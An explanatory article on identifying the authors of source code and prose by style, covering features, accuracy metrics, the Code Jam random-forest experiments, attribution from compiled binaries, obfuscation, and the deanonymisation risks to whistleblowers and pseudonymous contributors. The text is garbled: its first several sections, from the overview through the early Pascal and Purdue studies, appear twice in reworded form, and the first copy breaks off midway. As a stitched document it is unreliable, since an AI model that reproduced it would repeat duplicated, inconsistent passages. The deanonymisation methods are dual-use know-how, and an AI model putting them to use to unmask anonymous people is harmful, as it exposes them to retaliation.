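# Identifying the authors of source code and text with neural classifiers, and what it means for anonymous contributors

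## The task of identifying an author by style

Stylometry is the measurement of habits in writing or coding that differ between authors. Its best-known use is to identify who wrote an unsigned or disputed text. A researcher measures features such as sentence length or how often certain common words appear, then looks for the closest match among texts whose authors are known. Scholars have done this with Elizabethan plays and, in the early 1960s, with the Federalist Papers, a set of American political essays. Computer scientists later applied the method to source code, the text that programmers write and a machine translates and runs.

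Today a trained classifier usually does the matching. It learns from signed pieces and then scores unsigned ones, so comparing one anonymous program or post with thousands of possible authors takes little effort. This matters to contributors, meaning anyone who publishes code or text under a real name, a pseudonym or no name. Style can identify a writer even when the file carries no name. Connecting an anonymous or pseudonymous piece or account to a person is called deanonymisation.

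### Why code has a style

Stylometry depends on a person's habits staying fairly stable from one piece to the next and differing from other people's. Gray, Sallis and MacDonell (1997), in *Software Forensics*, wanted measurements that vary little within one programmer's work and a lot between programmers. A feature, which is any measurable property of a piece, has to meet both conditions. Indentation often fails the second. Most of the 178 C files that Krsul and Spafford (1996) measured in *Authorship Analysis* were indented by two, four or eight spaces, so a programmer who always uses four has a stable habit but shares it with many others.

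Code can have a style because a programming language's grammar leaves programmers many choices. This is less obvious than it is for text, since a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, rejects anything that breaks the grammar, and the result usually has to pass tests as well. Gray and colleagues print two C++ functions that compute a factorial, the product of the whole numbers up to n, and give the same answers. One runs a loop, has explanatory comments and uses names like "Counter". The other calls itself repeatedly, has no comments and uses single-letter names.

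Krsul and Spafford give a better example because the specification was tighter. Four graduate students at Purdue University each wrote a function to join two strings of characters into a third, without calling any outside code. All four functions used two loops, which did the same job in each. Yet all four students placed their curly brackets differently, one used a different kind of loop, and only one gave temporary variables names that described their purpose. Krsul and Spafford attribute these differences to habit, and say that programmers work faster and more reliably with constructs they already know.

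An author's style is only partly stable. Programmers pick up new habits with training, switch languages and follow their employer's conventions, and an automatic formatter can erase their personal layout. Horváth (2026) points out in *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* that students are a hard case because they are still acquiring the habits a classifier relies on. Prose style varies too. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) advises that the known samples should resemble the disputed document in genre and register and, for English, should contain several thousand words per candidate.

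Topic is a common confound in this field. Each writer tends to return to the same subjects, so a classifier that seems to recognise a writer may be recognising a topic. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, treat whether style can be fully separated from content as an open question. In code, the corresponding confound is the assignment or project.

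### Who wants an author named, and who is exposed

Security analysts want to know who wrote a virus, or whether a stranger has slipped code into a trusted program. *OCEAN* (Mächtle, Serr and colleagues, 2024) addresses the second problem by comparing the functions changed in a software update with those in the previous version and flagging any that look like a new author's work. Companies sometimes need to find who wrote an old module, and courts need to resolve authorship disputes. Gray and colleagues argued that code holds enough evidence of its author for legal use, but that courts would also need a way to quantify the strength of that evidence.

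Teachers want to know whether a student wrote the submitted program. This task differs from plagiarism detection, which compares two programs. Suppose a student copies a classmate's solution, then renames the variables, rewrites the comments and swaps one kind of loop for another. A good plagiarism detector should still match the two programs, but Krsul and Spafford argue that a good authorship classifier should attribute them to different people because the style now differs.

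The same tools can be used against people with good reasons to stay anonymous. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) describes a hypothetical abusive employer who uses stylometry to find out which employee wrote an anonymous complaint. Any whistleblower who publishes in their own words is in roughly the same position. *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014) gives the hypothetical example of a vindictive merchant who is offended by a review and searches for the reviewer's other accounts in order to harass them. If a pseudonymous developer also publishes under a real name, an investigator can use that work as the writing or code samples needed for comparison.

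A classifier can harm anonymous contributors even if it is usually wrong. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* reviews a blog experiment with 100,000 candidate authors, in which the classifier usually failed to find the right one. The paper still considers this a genuine privacy threat because the attacker's chances were so much better than a blind guess. That seems right to me only because an employer with a list of ten names can start asking questions.

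### Attribution, verification and linking

These people are asking different questions, and researchers have separate names for them.

Authorship attribution means deciding which of several candidates wrote a piece. For example, a company might find an unsigned script on its server and want to know which of the five developers with access wrote it. Authorship verification means deciding whether two pieces have the same author, or whether a piece fits one person's known work. A teacher who compares a student's final project with that student's six earlier assignments is doing verification, and won't learn who wrote the project if the answer is no.

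Linking applies the idea to whole accounts. For example, an investigator might try to match the account someone uses to review restaurants under a real name on one site with the account they use under a pseudonym on another. *Trilateral Large-Scale OSN Account Linkability Study* (2015) treats this as attribution with accounts in place of authors. For each unknown account on one social network, the method returns a ranked list of known accounts on another.

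Each of these tasks gets harder if the right answer may not be among the candidates. Such a problem is called open, and a problem is closed if the candidates are certain to include the right answer. The company's problem is closed if only those five developers could have reached the server, and open if a contractor might have had a password. The linking study made its problem closed by first removing every account that had no match on the other network, which a real investigator can't do.

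In a closed set, a classifier can pick the candidate with the highest score, but in an open set, as Miralles-González and colleagues explain, it also needs a threshold so that it can answer "none of these" when every score is too low. Choosing the threshold is difficult because raw scores depend on a text's length and topic as well as its author. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) tests systems on this task by taking 200 authors and providing samples from only 100 of them. The system must match new documents by those 100 authors and reject everything by the other 100.

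Mächtle and colleagues also distinguish systems that can only report that an author is unknown from systems that can tell unknown authors apart. The latter take two pieces by people who were not in the training data and predict whether the same person wrote both. They usually compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to pieces so that similar pieces lie close together. If two embeddings are close enough, the system reports a match.

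### How researchers score the answers

The usual measure for attribution is top-k accuracy, the share of pieces whose true author is among the model's k best guesses. Top-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy. For example, if a model ranks 50 candidates for each of 200 unsigned programs and puts the true author first for 120 programs, its top-1 accuracy is 120/200, or 60%. If it ranks the true author second to fifth for another 40, its top-5 accuracy is 160/200, or 80%.

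Top-1 and top-k accuracy are hard to interpret without the chance baseline. With N equally likely candidates, a random guess is right 1/N of the time, and a list of k different random guesses contains the true author k/N of the time. For 50 candidates, chance accuracy is 2% for top-1 and 10% for top-5. A top-10 accuracy of 12% would be barely above the 10% chance rate for 100 candidates, but six times the 2% chance rate for 500.

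In an open set, the true author may not be on the candidate list and the model may decline to answer, so its performance is measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of posts by listed authors that it identifies correctly. Suppose 40 of 100 anonymous posts come from people on the list, and the model names an author for 25 posts and is right about 20. Its precision is 20/25, or 80%, and its recall is 20/40, or 50%. With a lower threshold, the model might name an author for 60 posts and be right about 30, which raises recall to 75% but reduces precision to 50%. Someone who plans to accuse a person should care mostly about precision.

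For verification, researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of same-author pairs that a model correctly accepts against the share of different-author pairs that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area equals the probability that a random same-author pair gets a higher score than a random different-author pair. Suppose two same-author pairs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three different-author pairs score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The same-author pair has the higher score in five of the six possible comparisons, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Mächtle and colleagues report 0.86 for functions from seven open-source projects that were not in their model's training data.

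A verifier with a high AUC can still have very low precision. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* treats the curve's independence from how rare positive cases are as an advantage, but that rarity is what lowers precision when searching for one author among many. If a verifier accepts 90% of true matches and 1% of false ones, and is run on 10,000 accounts of which one belongs to the target, it will flag about 100 accounts belonging to other people, and probably the target's too. Any single flagged account has less than a 1% chance of being the target's.

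### From 18 Pascal programs to trained classifiers

Code stylometry started very small. Oman and Cook (1989), in *Programming Style Authorship Analysis*, wanted to detect software theft and plagiarism from typographic habits alone. They recorded yes-or-no markers, such as whether a program had blank lines or underscores in names, for 18 short Pascal programs by six authors. Mirza and Joy (2015), in *Style Analysis for Source Code Plagiarism Detection*, trace the programs to six computer science textbooks. Oman and Cook found the markers useful, but Krsul and Spafford thought the experiment was fundamentally flawed, and they seem to be right. Textbook code often passes through a formatter before printing, and the programs were mostly slight variations on the same tree-traversal routines. The markers were also crude. In almost 1,000 C files that Krsul and Spafford checked, the share of blank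 lines clustered around 10%, so checking whether a program has any blank lines distinguishes almost no one.

Their own experiment used 88 C programs by 29 students, staff and faculty members at Purdue. Discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, assigned 73% of the programs to the right person, while random guessing would get about 3% right. It got every program right for 17 of the 29 programmers and every program wrong for two. One programmer with poor results had changed style considerably within two months, and the researchers suspected this programmer may have relied on other students' old projects. Another had a perfectly consistent style and always marked the end of a block with a comment, but no feature measured that habit.

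Krsul and Spafford then tried neural networks and other classifiers, and the best cut the error rate to 2% or less. I give more weight to the 73% figure.

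## The task of identifying an author by style

Stylometry is the measurement of habits in writing or coding that differ between authors. It is best known for identifying who wrote an unsigned or disputed text. A researcher measures features such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, does the same for texts whose authors are known, and looks for the closest match. Scholars have done this with English Renaissance plays and, in the early 1960s, with the Federalist Papers, a set of American political essays. Computer scientists later applied the method to source code.

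Today a trained classifier usually does the matching. It learns from signed pieces and then scores unsigned ones, so comparing one anonymous program or post with many possible authors takes little effort. This affects contributors, meaning anyone who publishes code or text, whether under a real name, a pseudonym or no name. Deanonymisation means connecting an anonymous or pseudonymous piece or account to a person, and style can make this possible even when the file carries no name.

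### Why code has a style

Stylometry works only if a person's habits stay fairly stable from one piece to the next and differ from other people's. Gray, Sallis and MacDonell (1997), in *Software Forensics*, wanted measurements with low variability within a programmer and high variability between programmers. A feature, meaning any measurable property of a piece, has to meet both conditions. Indentation often fails the second. Krsul and Spafford (1996), in *Authorship Analysis*, measured 178 files of C code and found that most were indented by two, four or eight spaces, so a programmer who always uses four is consistent but hard to identify by indentation alone, because many others do the same.

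Code can also have a style, though this is less obvious. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, rejects anything that breaks the language's grammar, and the code usually has to pass tests as well. But the grammar still allows many ways to write the same program. Gray and colleagues print two C++ functions that give the same answers when computing a factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. One runs a loop, has explanatory comments and uses names like "Counter". The other calls itself repeatedly, has no comments and uses single-letter names.

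Krsul and Spafford give a better example, because their specification was tighter. Four graduate students at Purdue University each wrote a function to join two strings of characters into a third, without calling any outside code. All four used two loops, and the loops did the same job. But each student placed the curly brackets differently, one preferred a different kind of loop, and only one gave temporary variables names that described their purpose. Krsul and Spafford attribute these differences to habit, and say that programmers work faster and more reliably with constructs they already know.

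An author's style is only partly stable. Programmers pick up new habits with training, switch languages and follow their employer's conventions, and an automatic formatter can erase a personal layout. Horváth (2026), in *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education*, points out that students are a hard case because they are still acquiring the habits that a classifier has to find. Prose style varies too. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) advises that the known samples should resemble the disputed document in genre and register and, for English, should total several thousand words per candidate.

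Topic is also a confound, because each person tends to write about the same subjects repeatedly, and a classifier that seems to recognise a writer may be recognising a subject. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, treat it as an open question whether style can be separated from content. In code, the equivalent of topic is the assignment or the project.

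### Who wants an author named, and who is exposed

Security analysts want to know who wrote a virus, or whether a stranger has slipped code into a trusted program. *OCEAN* (Mächtle, Serr and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that can help with the second problem by comparing the functions that changed in a software update with those in the previous version and flagging any that look like a new author's work. Companies sometimes need to find whoever wrote an old module, and courts have to resolve authorship disputes. Gray and colleagues argued that code holds enough evidence of its author for legal use, but that courts would also need a way to quantify the strength of that evidence.

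Teachers want to know whether a student wrote the submitted program. This differs from plagiarism detection, which compares two programs. Suppose a student copies a classmate's solution, then renames the variables, rewrites the comments and swaps one kind of loop for another. A good plagiarism detector should still match the two programs, but Krsul and Spafford argue that a good authorship classifier should attribute them to different people because the style now differs.

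The same tools work against people with good reasons to stay anonymous. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) describes an abusive employer who uses stylometry to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint. Any whistleblower who publishes in their own words is in roughly the same position. *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes a vindictive merchant who is offended by some reviews and looks for the reviewer's other accounts to harass them. A pseudonymous developer who also publishes under a real name has already supplied the samples an investigator would need.

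An attribution method can do harm even if it is usually wrong, because an employer with a list of ten names can start asking questions. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* reviews a blog experiment with 100,000 candidate authors in which the classifier usually failed to find the right one. The paper still considers this a genuine privacy threat because the attacker's chances rose far above those of a blind guess.

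### Attribution, verification and linking

These people have different questions, and researchers have separate names for them.

Authorship attribution means deciding which of several candidates wrote a piece. For example, a company might find an unsigned script on a server that five developers had access to and want to know which of them wrote it. Authorship verification means deciding whether two pieces have the same author, or whether a piece fits one person's known work. A teacher does this when comparing a student's final project with the student's six earlier assignments. If the teacher decides that the student didn't write the project, the comparison doesn't identify who did.

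Account linking is the task of matching accounts that belong to the same person, such as someone who reviews restaurants under a real name on one site and under a pseudonym on another. *Trilateral Large-Scale OSN Account Linkability Study* (2015) treats this as authorship attribution, with accounts in place of authors. For each unknown account on one social network, the method returns a ranked list of known accounts on another.

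Each of these tasks gets harder if the right answer may be missing. A problem is closed if the true author is certainly among the candidates, and open otherwise. The company's problem is closed only if nobody besides those five developers, such as a contractor with a password, could have reached the server. The linking study made its problem closed by first removing every account that had no match on the other network, which a real investigator can't do.

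In a closed set, a classifier can pick the candidate with the highest score. Miralles-González and colleagues explain that in an open set it also needs a threshold, so that it can answer "none of these" when even the best score falls below it. Choosing the threshold is difficult because raw scores depend on a text's length and topic as well as its author. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) tests a system with 200 authors, treating only 100 of them as known. The system must then match further documents to those 100 and reject everything by the others.

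Mächtle and colleagues also distinguish systems that can only report that an author is unknown from systems that can tell unknown authors apart. Their own system takes two pieces by people who never appeared in its training data and decides whether one person wrote both. A model turns each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar pieces lie close together. If the two embeddings are close enough, the system reports a match.

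### How researchers score the answers

The usual measure of attribution is top-k accuracy, the share of pieces whose true author is among the model's k best guesses. Top-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model has to match 200 unsigned programs to 50 candidate authors. If it ranks the true author first for 120 programs, its top-1 accuracy is 120/200, or 60%. If it ranks the true author second to fifth for another 40, its top-5 accuracy is 160/200, or 80%.

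Neither number means much without the chance baseline. With N equally likely candidates, a blind guess is right 1/N of the time, and a list of k different blind guesses contains the true author k/N of the time. With 50 candidates, chance is 2% for top-1 accuracy and 10% for top-5. A top-10 accuracy of 12% is barely better than the 10% chance rate with 100 candidates, but six times the 2% chance rate with 500.

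Open sets need other measures, since the model may decline to answer. Precision is the share of the model's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of posts by people on the candidate list that it identifies correctly. Suppose 40 of 100 anonymous posts come from people on the list, and the model names an author for 25 posts and is right about 20. Its precision is 20/25, or 80%, and its recall is 20/40, or 50%. If a lower threshold makes the model name an author for 60 posts and it is right about 30, recall rises to 75% but precision falls to 50%. Someone who plans to accuse a person should care mostly about precision.

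For verification, researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of same-author pairs that a model correctly accepts against the share of different-author pairs that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area equals the probability that a random same-author pair gets a higher score than a random different-author pair. Suppose two same-author pairs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three different-author pairs score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The same-author pair scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Mächtle and colleagues report 0.86 for compiled functions from seven open-source projects that they had kept out of training.

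A verifier can have a high AUC and still have very low precision. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* treats the curve's independence from how rare positive cases are as an advantage. But that rarity is the main difficulty in finding one person among many accounts. If a verifier accepts 90% of true matches and only 1% of false ones, and is run on 10,000 accounts of which one belongs to the target, it will flag about 100 innocent accounts and probably the right one too. Each flagged account then has less than a 1% chance of being the target's.

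### From 18 Pascal programs to trained classifiers

Code stylometry started small. Oman and Cook (1989), in *Programming Style Authorship Analysis*, wanted to detect software theft and plagiarism from typographic habits. For 18 short Pascal programs by six authors, they recorded yes-or-no markers, such as whether a program had blank lines or used underscores in names. Mirza and Joy (2015), in *Style Analysis for Source Code Plagiarism Detection*, trace the programs to six computer science textbooks. Oman and Cook found the markers useful, but Krsul and Spafford thought the experiment fundamentally flawed, with good reason. Textbook code often passes through a formatter, and the tree-traversal routines in the sample differed only slightly from one another. The markers were also crude. In almost 1,000 C files that Krsul and Spafford checked, the share of blank lines clustered around 10%, so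 checking whether a program has any blank lines distinguishes almost no authors.

Their own experiment used 88 C programs by 29 students, staff and faculty members at Purdue. Discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, assigned 73% of the programs to the right person, where chance would give about 3%. It got every program right for 17 of the 29 programmers and every program wrong for two. One programmer with poor results had changed style considerably within two months. The researchers thought this was probably because the programmer had relied on class projects from earlier semesters. Another programmer with poor results always added a comment to mark the end of a block, but no feature measured that habit.

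Krsul and Spafford then tried neural networks and other classifiers, and the best two cut the error to 2% or less. That result depended on first transforming the data to separate the known authors as far as possible. With a transformation that did not use the authors' identities, the same two classifiers got about a quarter of the programs wrong. Because there were 49 features and only 88 programs, much of the near-perfect score may come from the first transformation, so the 73% is the safer figure.

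Later work relied mainly on machine learning. For prose, *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) describes a shift from hand-picked features to neural networks and then to pretrained language models. For code, the best overview is *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026), a survey that screened 135 publications and kept 47 from 2012 to 2025. Neural networks appear in 32 of those studies, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, appear in 23.

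The 47 studies vary more in their methods than in their tests. Most test attribution, in which a classifier picks an author from a closed set, and only two examine verification on its own. Google Code Jam, a former programming contest with a public archive of solutions, supplied data for 25 of the studies, and the code-hosting site GitHub for 15. Code by several authors is almost completely absent, although most software is written that way. Horváth and colleagues say researchers prefer attribution because labelled data are easy to get and accuracy is easy to compute.

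Other surveys find the same imbalance. Of the 13 earlier systems that Mächtle and colleagues compare with their own, eight assume a closed set and just one can tell unknown authors apart. *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (2021) found that every system it reviewed assumes a closed set, which is odd for malware, because its authors try to stay off any list of candidates. Researchers who study prose have done somewhat better. PAN, an annual series of shared competitions, set an open-set task in 2019 and has run verification tasks in several years.

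Contest entries, coursework, shared repositories and prose preserve an author's habits to different degrees. They also differ in how much a classifier can rely on other cues, such as a reused template or a set assignment. Horváth measured a mean top-1 accuracy of 93.8% on one set of contest solutions and 9.4% on the final code of student projects, so accuracy in one kind of study does not predict accuracy in another.

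## Feature extraction in programming-contest experiments

Most later work on code attribution compares its results with those in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015). Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues matched C++ programs to their authors among 250 candidates and then among 1,600, when the largest earlier experiment they knew of had 46. Yemets and Horváth (2026), in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, still call the 2015 experiment the dominant benchmark. Its features are hand-built, meaning the researchers decided in advance what to count, whereas many later models learn their features from the code.

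### Why the researchers used a contest

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used code from Google Code Jam, where everyone in a round solves the same problems, to avoid confounding authorship with topic. They give the example of an open-source project in which Alice writes the network code and Bob the user interface, so a classifier could separate their files by function alone.

The researchers' main dataset has 250 contestants from 2014 who all solved the same nine problems. *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style*, the team's own summary published by Princeton CITP, reports that each contestant's nine files were about 70 lines each, or roughly 630 lines in total. The researchers trained the classifier on everyone's solutions to eight problems, then used it to identify who wrote each solution to the ninth. They held out each problem in turn and averaged the results,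 a procedure known as cross-validation.

All 250 test files solve the same contest problem, which no training file solves, so a program's function doesn't help the classifier identify its author. Chance accuracy is 0.4%.

### From a file to a syntax tree

Earlier systems relied mostly on word counts, layout and n-grams (runs of n consecutive characters or words). N-grams capture favourite names and keywords, but they miss structural habits, such as nesting one condition inside another. To measure structure, the researchers needed a parser, a program that analyses the grammar of code and builds an abstract syntax tree. For the statement `x = a + 1`, the tree has an assignment at the top, with `x` and an addition below it, and `a` and `1` below the addition. The tree omits spaces and comments.

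An ordinary C++ parser needs complete code and may fail if a function uses a type defined in a missing file. The researchers used a fuzzy parser called Joern, which builds trees for whatever it can parse and skips the rest, so the method also works on fragments. Joern gives each inner node of the tree one of 58 types, such as an if statement or a function call.

### Three types of feature

Lexical features come from the program's words. They include how often each word occurs, how many comments and functions there are relative to the file's length, and how deeply loops and conditions are nested. There are only six layout features, and they describe spacing, such as whether most opening braces start a new line.

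Syntactic features come mainly from the syntax tree. They include how often each node type occurs, its usual depth and how often one type appears directly below another. These connected pairs were the most useful features. The researchers also weighted some features by TF-IDF, which is high for a term that is frequent in one document and rare in the others. They counted a node type as rare if few authors used it.

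Here is an invented example. Ana and Ben each write a C function that adds up the positive numbers in an array. Ana writes:

```c
int sum_positive(int *a, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (a[i] > 0) {
            total += a[i];
        }
    }
    return total;
}
```

Ben writes:

```c
int sp(int *v, int k)
{
	int s = 0;
	while (k--)
		s += v[k] > 0 ? v[k] : 0;
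	return s;
}
```

Both functions return the same sum, but many of their feature values differ.

| Feature | Type | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening braces start a new line | Layout | No | Yes |
| Indentation uses tabs | Layout | No | Yes |
| Uses of the word `total` | Lexical | 3 | 0 |
| Uses of `while` | Lexical | 0 | 1 |
| Deepest nesting of loops and conditions | Lexical | 2 | 1 |
| If statement directly inside a block | Syntactic | 1 | 0 |
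| Conditional expression directly inside an assignment | Syntactic | 0 | 1 |
| Return statements | Syntactic | 1 | 1 |

The real feature set also divides many counts by the file's length and takes the logarithm of the result. Each program becomes a row of numbers, and with 250 contestants each row had about 120,000 entries.

Some of these features are easier to change than others. An automatic formatter could give Ben's function Ana's layout in a second, and the first two rows would then match. Renaming a variable is nearly as easy. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) point out in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* that the tree is much harder to change, because a small edit there can alter what the program does.

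### Choosing features by information gain

Most of the 120,000 features are useless or worse. If the word `banana` appears in a single training file, a classifier may learn that anyone who writes `banana` is that file's author. The researchers therefore kept only features with positive information gain, which measures how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the author:

IG(A, M) = H(A) − H(A | M)

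Here A is the author, M is the feature and H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If candidate i has probability pᵢ, H(A) is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which equals log₂ N for N equally likely candidates. H(A | M) is the average uncertainty about the author that remains once the feature is known.

Suppose there are four equally likely candidates, so H(A) is 2 bits. If Ana and Cleo always keep the opening brace on the same line, and Ben and Dan always put it on a new line, then checking the brace leaves two candidates. That is 1 bit of remaining uncertainty, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If all four programmers write exactly one return statement per function, counting return statements has zero gain. The gain from checking the brace is also zero if each programmer puts it on a new line in half of their files, because a habit has to be consistent as well as distinctive to help identify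 someone.

Distinguishing among 250 candidates takes log₂ 250, or about 7.97, bits of information. A yes-or-no feature provides at most one bit, so at least eight would be needed even if programmers' habits were perfectly consistent. Real habits are much less consistent, and the researchers ended up with 928 features. About 55% of these were lexical, 44% syntactic and 1% layout. Accuracy on the main dataset rose from 91.78% with all features to 95.08% with the selected ones.

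This selection method scores each feature separately, so it discards habits that are individually useless for identifying the author, even when they would be very useful in combination.

### The random forest

The classifier is a random forest of 300 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions about feature values, such as whether `while` is common in the file, and each path through the questions ends at an author. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the files. At each branch, the training procedure picks the best question from a small random subset of the features, about ten when there are 928. This randomness keeps the trees from all making the same mistakes.

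To classify a new file, the forest takes one vote from each tree and picks the author with the most votes. That author's share of the votes serves as a measure of confidence. If 120 of the 300 trees vote for Ana, 45 for Ben, and fewer for each of the other authors, the forest picks Ana with 40% confidence and ranks Ben second.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used this share to handle open sets. They trained a forest on 30 programmers and rejected any answer with less than 15% of the votes. This rule rejected all 420 files by 30 outsiders, but it also rejected four correct answers among 150 files by the known programmers. One outsider's file reached 14.7%, just below the threshold.

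Verification was less accurate. The researchers trained random forests to separate one programmer's code from a mixture of other people's, then tested them on files by that programmer and by a stranger. The forests identified all of the programmer's own files, but also attributed about 18% of the stranger's files to the programmer, an error rate too high for a teacher to accuse anyone on that basis.

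### Accuracy with 250 and 1,600 programmers

The best-known figures come from tests with different levels of control.

| Candidates, with nine files each | Problems | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 250 from 2014 | Same nine for everyone | 95.08% |
| 250 from 2012 | Same nine for everyone | 96.83% |
| 250 from 2008–2014 | Mixed | 98.04% |
| 1,600 from 2008–2014 | Mixed | 92.83% |

The researchers chose the features using the 2014 data, then tested them on the 2012 data, which had different people and problems. Accuracy didn't fall, which suggests that the features weren't merely fitted to quirks of the 2014 files.

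The 95% figure is a better measure of style than the 98% in the abstract. When contestants have solved different problems, the classifier can partly rely on what the programs do, which the researchers suggest explains the higher score. The 1,600-programmer test has the same flaw, though its 92.83% accuracy is still far above the roughly 0.06% expected by chance. Later papers cite different figures for this test because the original gives 92.83% in its introduction and results but 94% in its abstract and conclusion.

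Features from the syntax tree account for much of the improvement over earlier work. Among 62 contestants, accuracy was 97.67% with all features, 96.06% with syntactic features alone, and 88.89% without them. When the researchers tried an older n-gram method on 250 contestants, it reached only 63.42%.

### Harder problems, later years and obfuscated code

Harder problems made authors easier to identify. For 62 contestants who had solved 14 problems, accuracy was 99.31% on the seven harder ones and 95.62% on the seven easier ones. Skill seemed to have a separate effect, since accuracy was lower, at 91.24%, for another 62 contestants who had solved only seven easier problems. The researchers suggest that programmers develop a more distinctive style as they improve, or that better programmers had one from the start.

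Another possible explanation is file length, since longer files give a classifier more to measure. The average file was 83 lines long for the harder problems, 76 for the easier ones and 68 for the less successful contestants, so accuracy rose with the amount of code.

Coding style also seemed fairly stable over two years. The researchers found 25 people who had entered in both 2012 and 2014, trained the classifier on eight files each from 2012, and tested it on one file each from 2014. It identified 24 of the 25 correctly (96%), compared with 98.04% when all the files came from 2014. This is limited evidence, because there were only 25 test files and everyone was writing for the same contest both times.

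The team also tested obfuscators, tools that make code hard to read without changing what it does. Stunnix, a commercial tool, renames functions and variables, scrambles comments and strips out spaces. Accuracy for 20 programmers stayed around 99% because the syntax tree remained the same. The more aggressive Tigress turns each function into a small interpreter that runs an encoded version of the original. Accuracy for 20 C programmers fell from 95.91% to 67.22%, still far above the 5% expected by chance.

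Tigress would be of little use to an anonymous open-source contributor. It expanded one 21-line program to 537 unreadable lines, and the programs it obfuscated ran nine times slower.

### Identifying authors from compiled programs

Many programs circulate only as binaries, the files of machine instructions that a compiler produces. Compilation removes comments, layout and usually most variable names, and an optimising compiler may also rearrange the program to make it faster. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) tested whether an author's style survives these changes by compiling Code Jam solutions and trying to identify who wrote them from the binaries.

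The researchers began with disassembly, which translates machine code into readable instructions such as "add" or "move". One of their two disassemblers also recovered text strings, any surviving function names and a control-flow graph, which maps the order in which blocks of instructions can run. They then used the Hex-Rays decompiler, which tries to reconstruct C-like source code. The reconstruction is clumsy, typically turning 70 lines of original code into about 900, but Joern could parse it, so they could extract syntactic features much as before.

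Mächtle and colleagues warn that a decompiler follows its own conventions, which may not match the programmer's. Decompiled code therefore reflects both the programmer's choices and the decompiler's conventions.

This process produced about 705,000 features from 900 binaries by 100 contestants. A random forest that used all of them was right just over 30% of the time, probably because its trees kept drawing features whose value was almost always zero. Selecting features by information gain left fewer than 2,000 and raised accuracy to 90%. Removing features that largely duplicated one another then left 53 and raised accuracy to 96%.

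Choosing 53 features out of 705,000 risks overfitting, especially since the researchers had used the same binaries for selection and testing. To check for this, they applied the same 53 features to 100 other contestants, and accuracy was again 96%. With 600 contestants, accuracy was 83%, compared with 0.17% for random guessing. With only one training file per person, accuracy among 100 candidates was 65%.

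Of the 53 features, 39 describe short sequences of machine instructions, ten come from decompiled code and four from the control-flow graph. The informative ones include arithmetic and stack operations, as well as how programs handle files and initialise variables. Ben's preference for a conditional expression might survive compilation as a characteristic sequence of instructions, even though the binary looks nothing like his source code.

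The researchers also tried to predict 150 features of the original source from the decompiled version. The predicted and original feature vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means two vectors are proportional. Comparing the decompiled features directly with the originals gave only 0.35. They conclude that style survives in transformed form. The 0.81 probably overstates how much survives, since a model that predicted typical values for every program could also score well. For individual features, the correlation between predicted and true values averaged a modest 0.32.

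Compiler optimisation did little to hide authors. With 100 contestants, accuracy fell from 96% without optimisation to 93% at the first level and 89% at the second and third. These figures assume that the investigator knows the compiler and its settings and can compile the training files the same way. Earlier research had shown that software can usually identify those settings from the binary.

Stripping symbols, which deletes the stored names of functions and variables, had a larger effect and reduced accuracy by 24%. Accuracy had therefore depended a good deal on those names. The researchers still conclude that stripping is not enough to make a binary anonymous, which seems right because most of the accuracy remained.

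They also tested their classifier on two samples from outside the contest. Accuracy was 65% for 50 programmers with code on GitHub, although some of that may reflect the subject of each project. On Nulled.IO, a leaked hacker forum, they found 13 programs by four members. The classifier correctly attributed the programs of three members and rejected the single program by the fourth, but four people are far too few to estimate accuracy.

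### Limits of contest data

The contest design controls well for what a program does, but contestants also reuse their own code. A commenter on the Princeton CITP summary had entered Code Jam for several years and built every solution from the same skeleton, which included code for reading files and printing results. The commenter found it "utterly unsurprising" that a model could match such files.

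*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) measured the effect with 1,632 C++ files by 204 contestants. Most contestants copied personal templates from one solution to the next, often including functions the program never used. Removing unused code from the test files cut the accuracy of the 2015 method by 48%. When the researchers also removed it from the training files and retrained the classifier, accuracy was only 7% below the original level. Contest code therefore does contain style beyond the templates, but a classifier trained on the raw files depends heavily on copied code.

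A template is a kind of habit, and an investigator might use one to identify a person's other contest entries. But there is little reason to expect the same template in a patch to a web browser.

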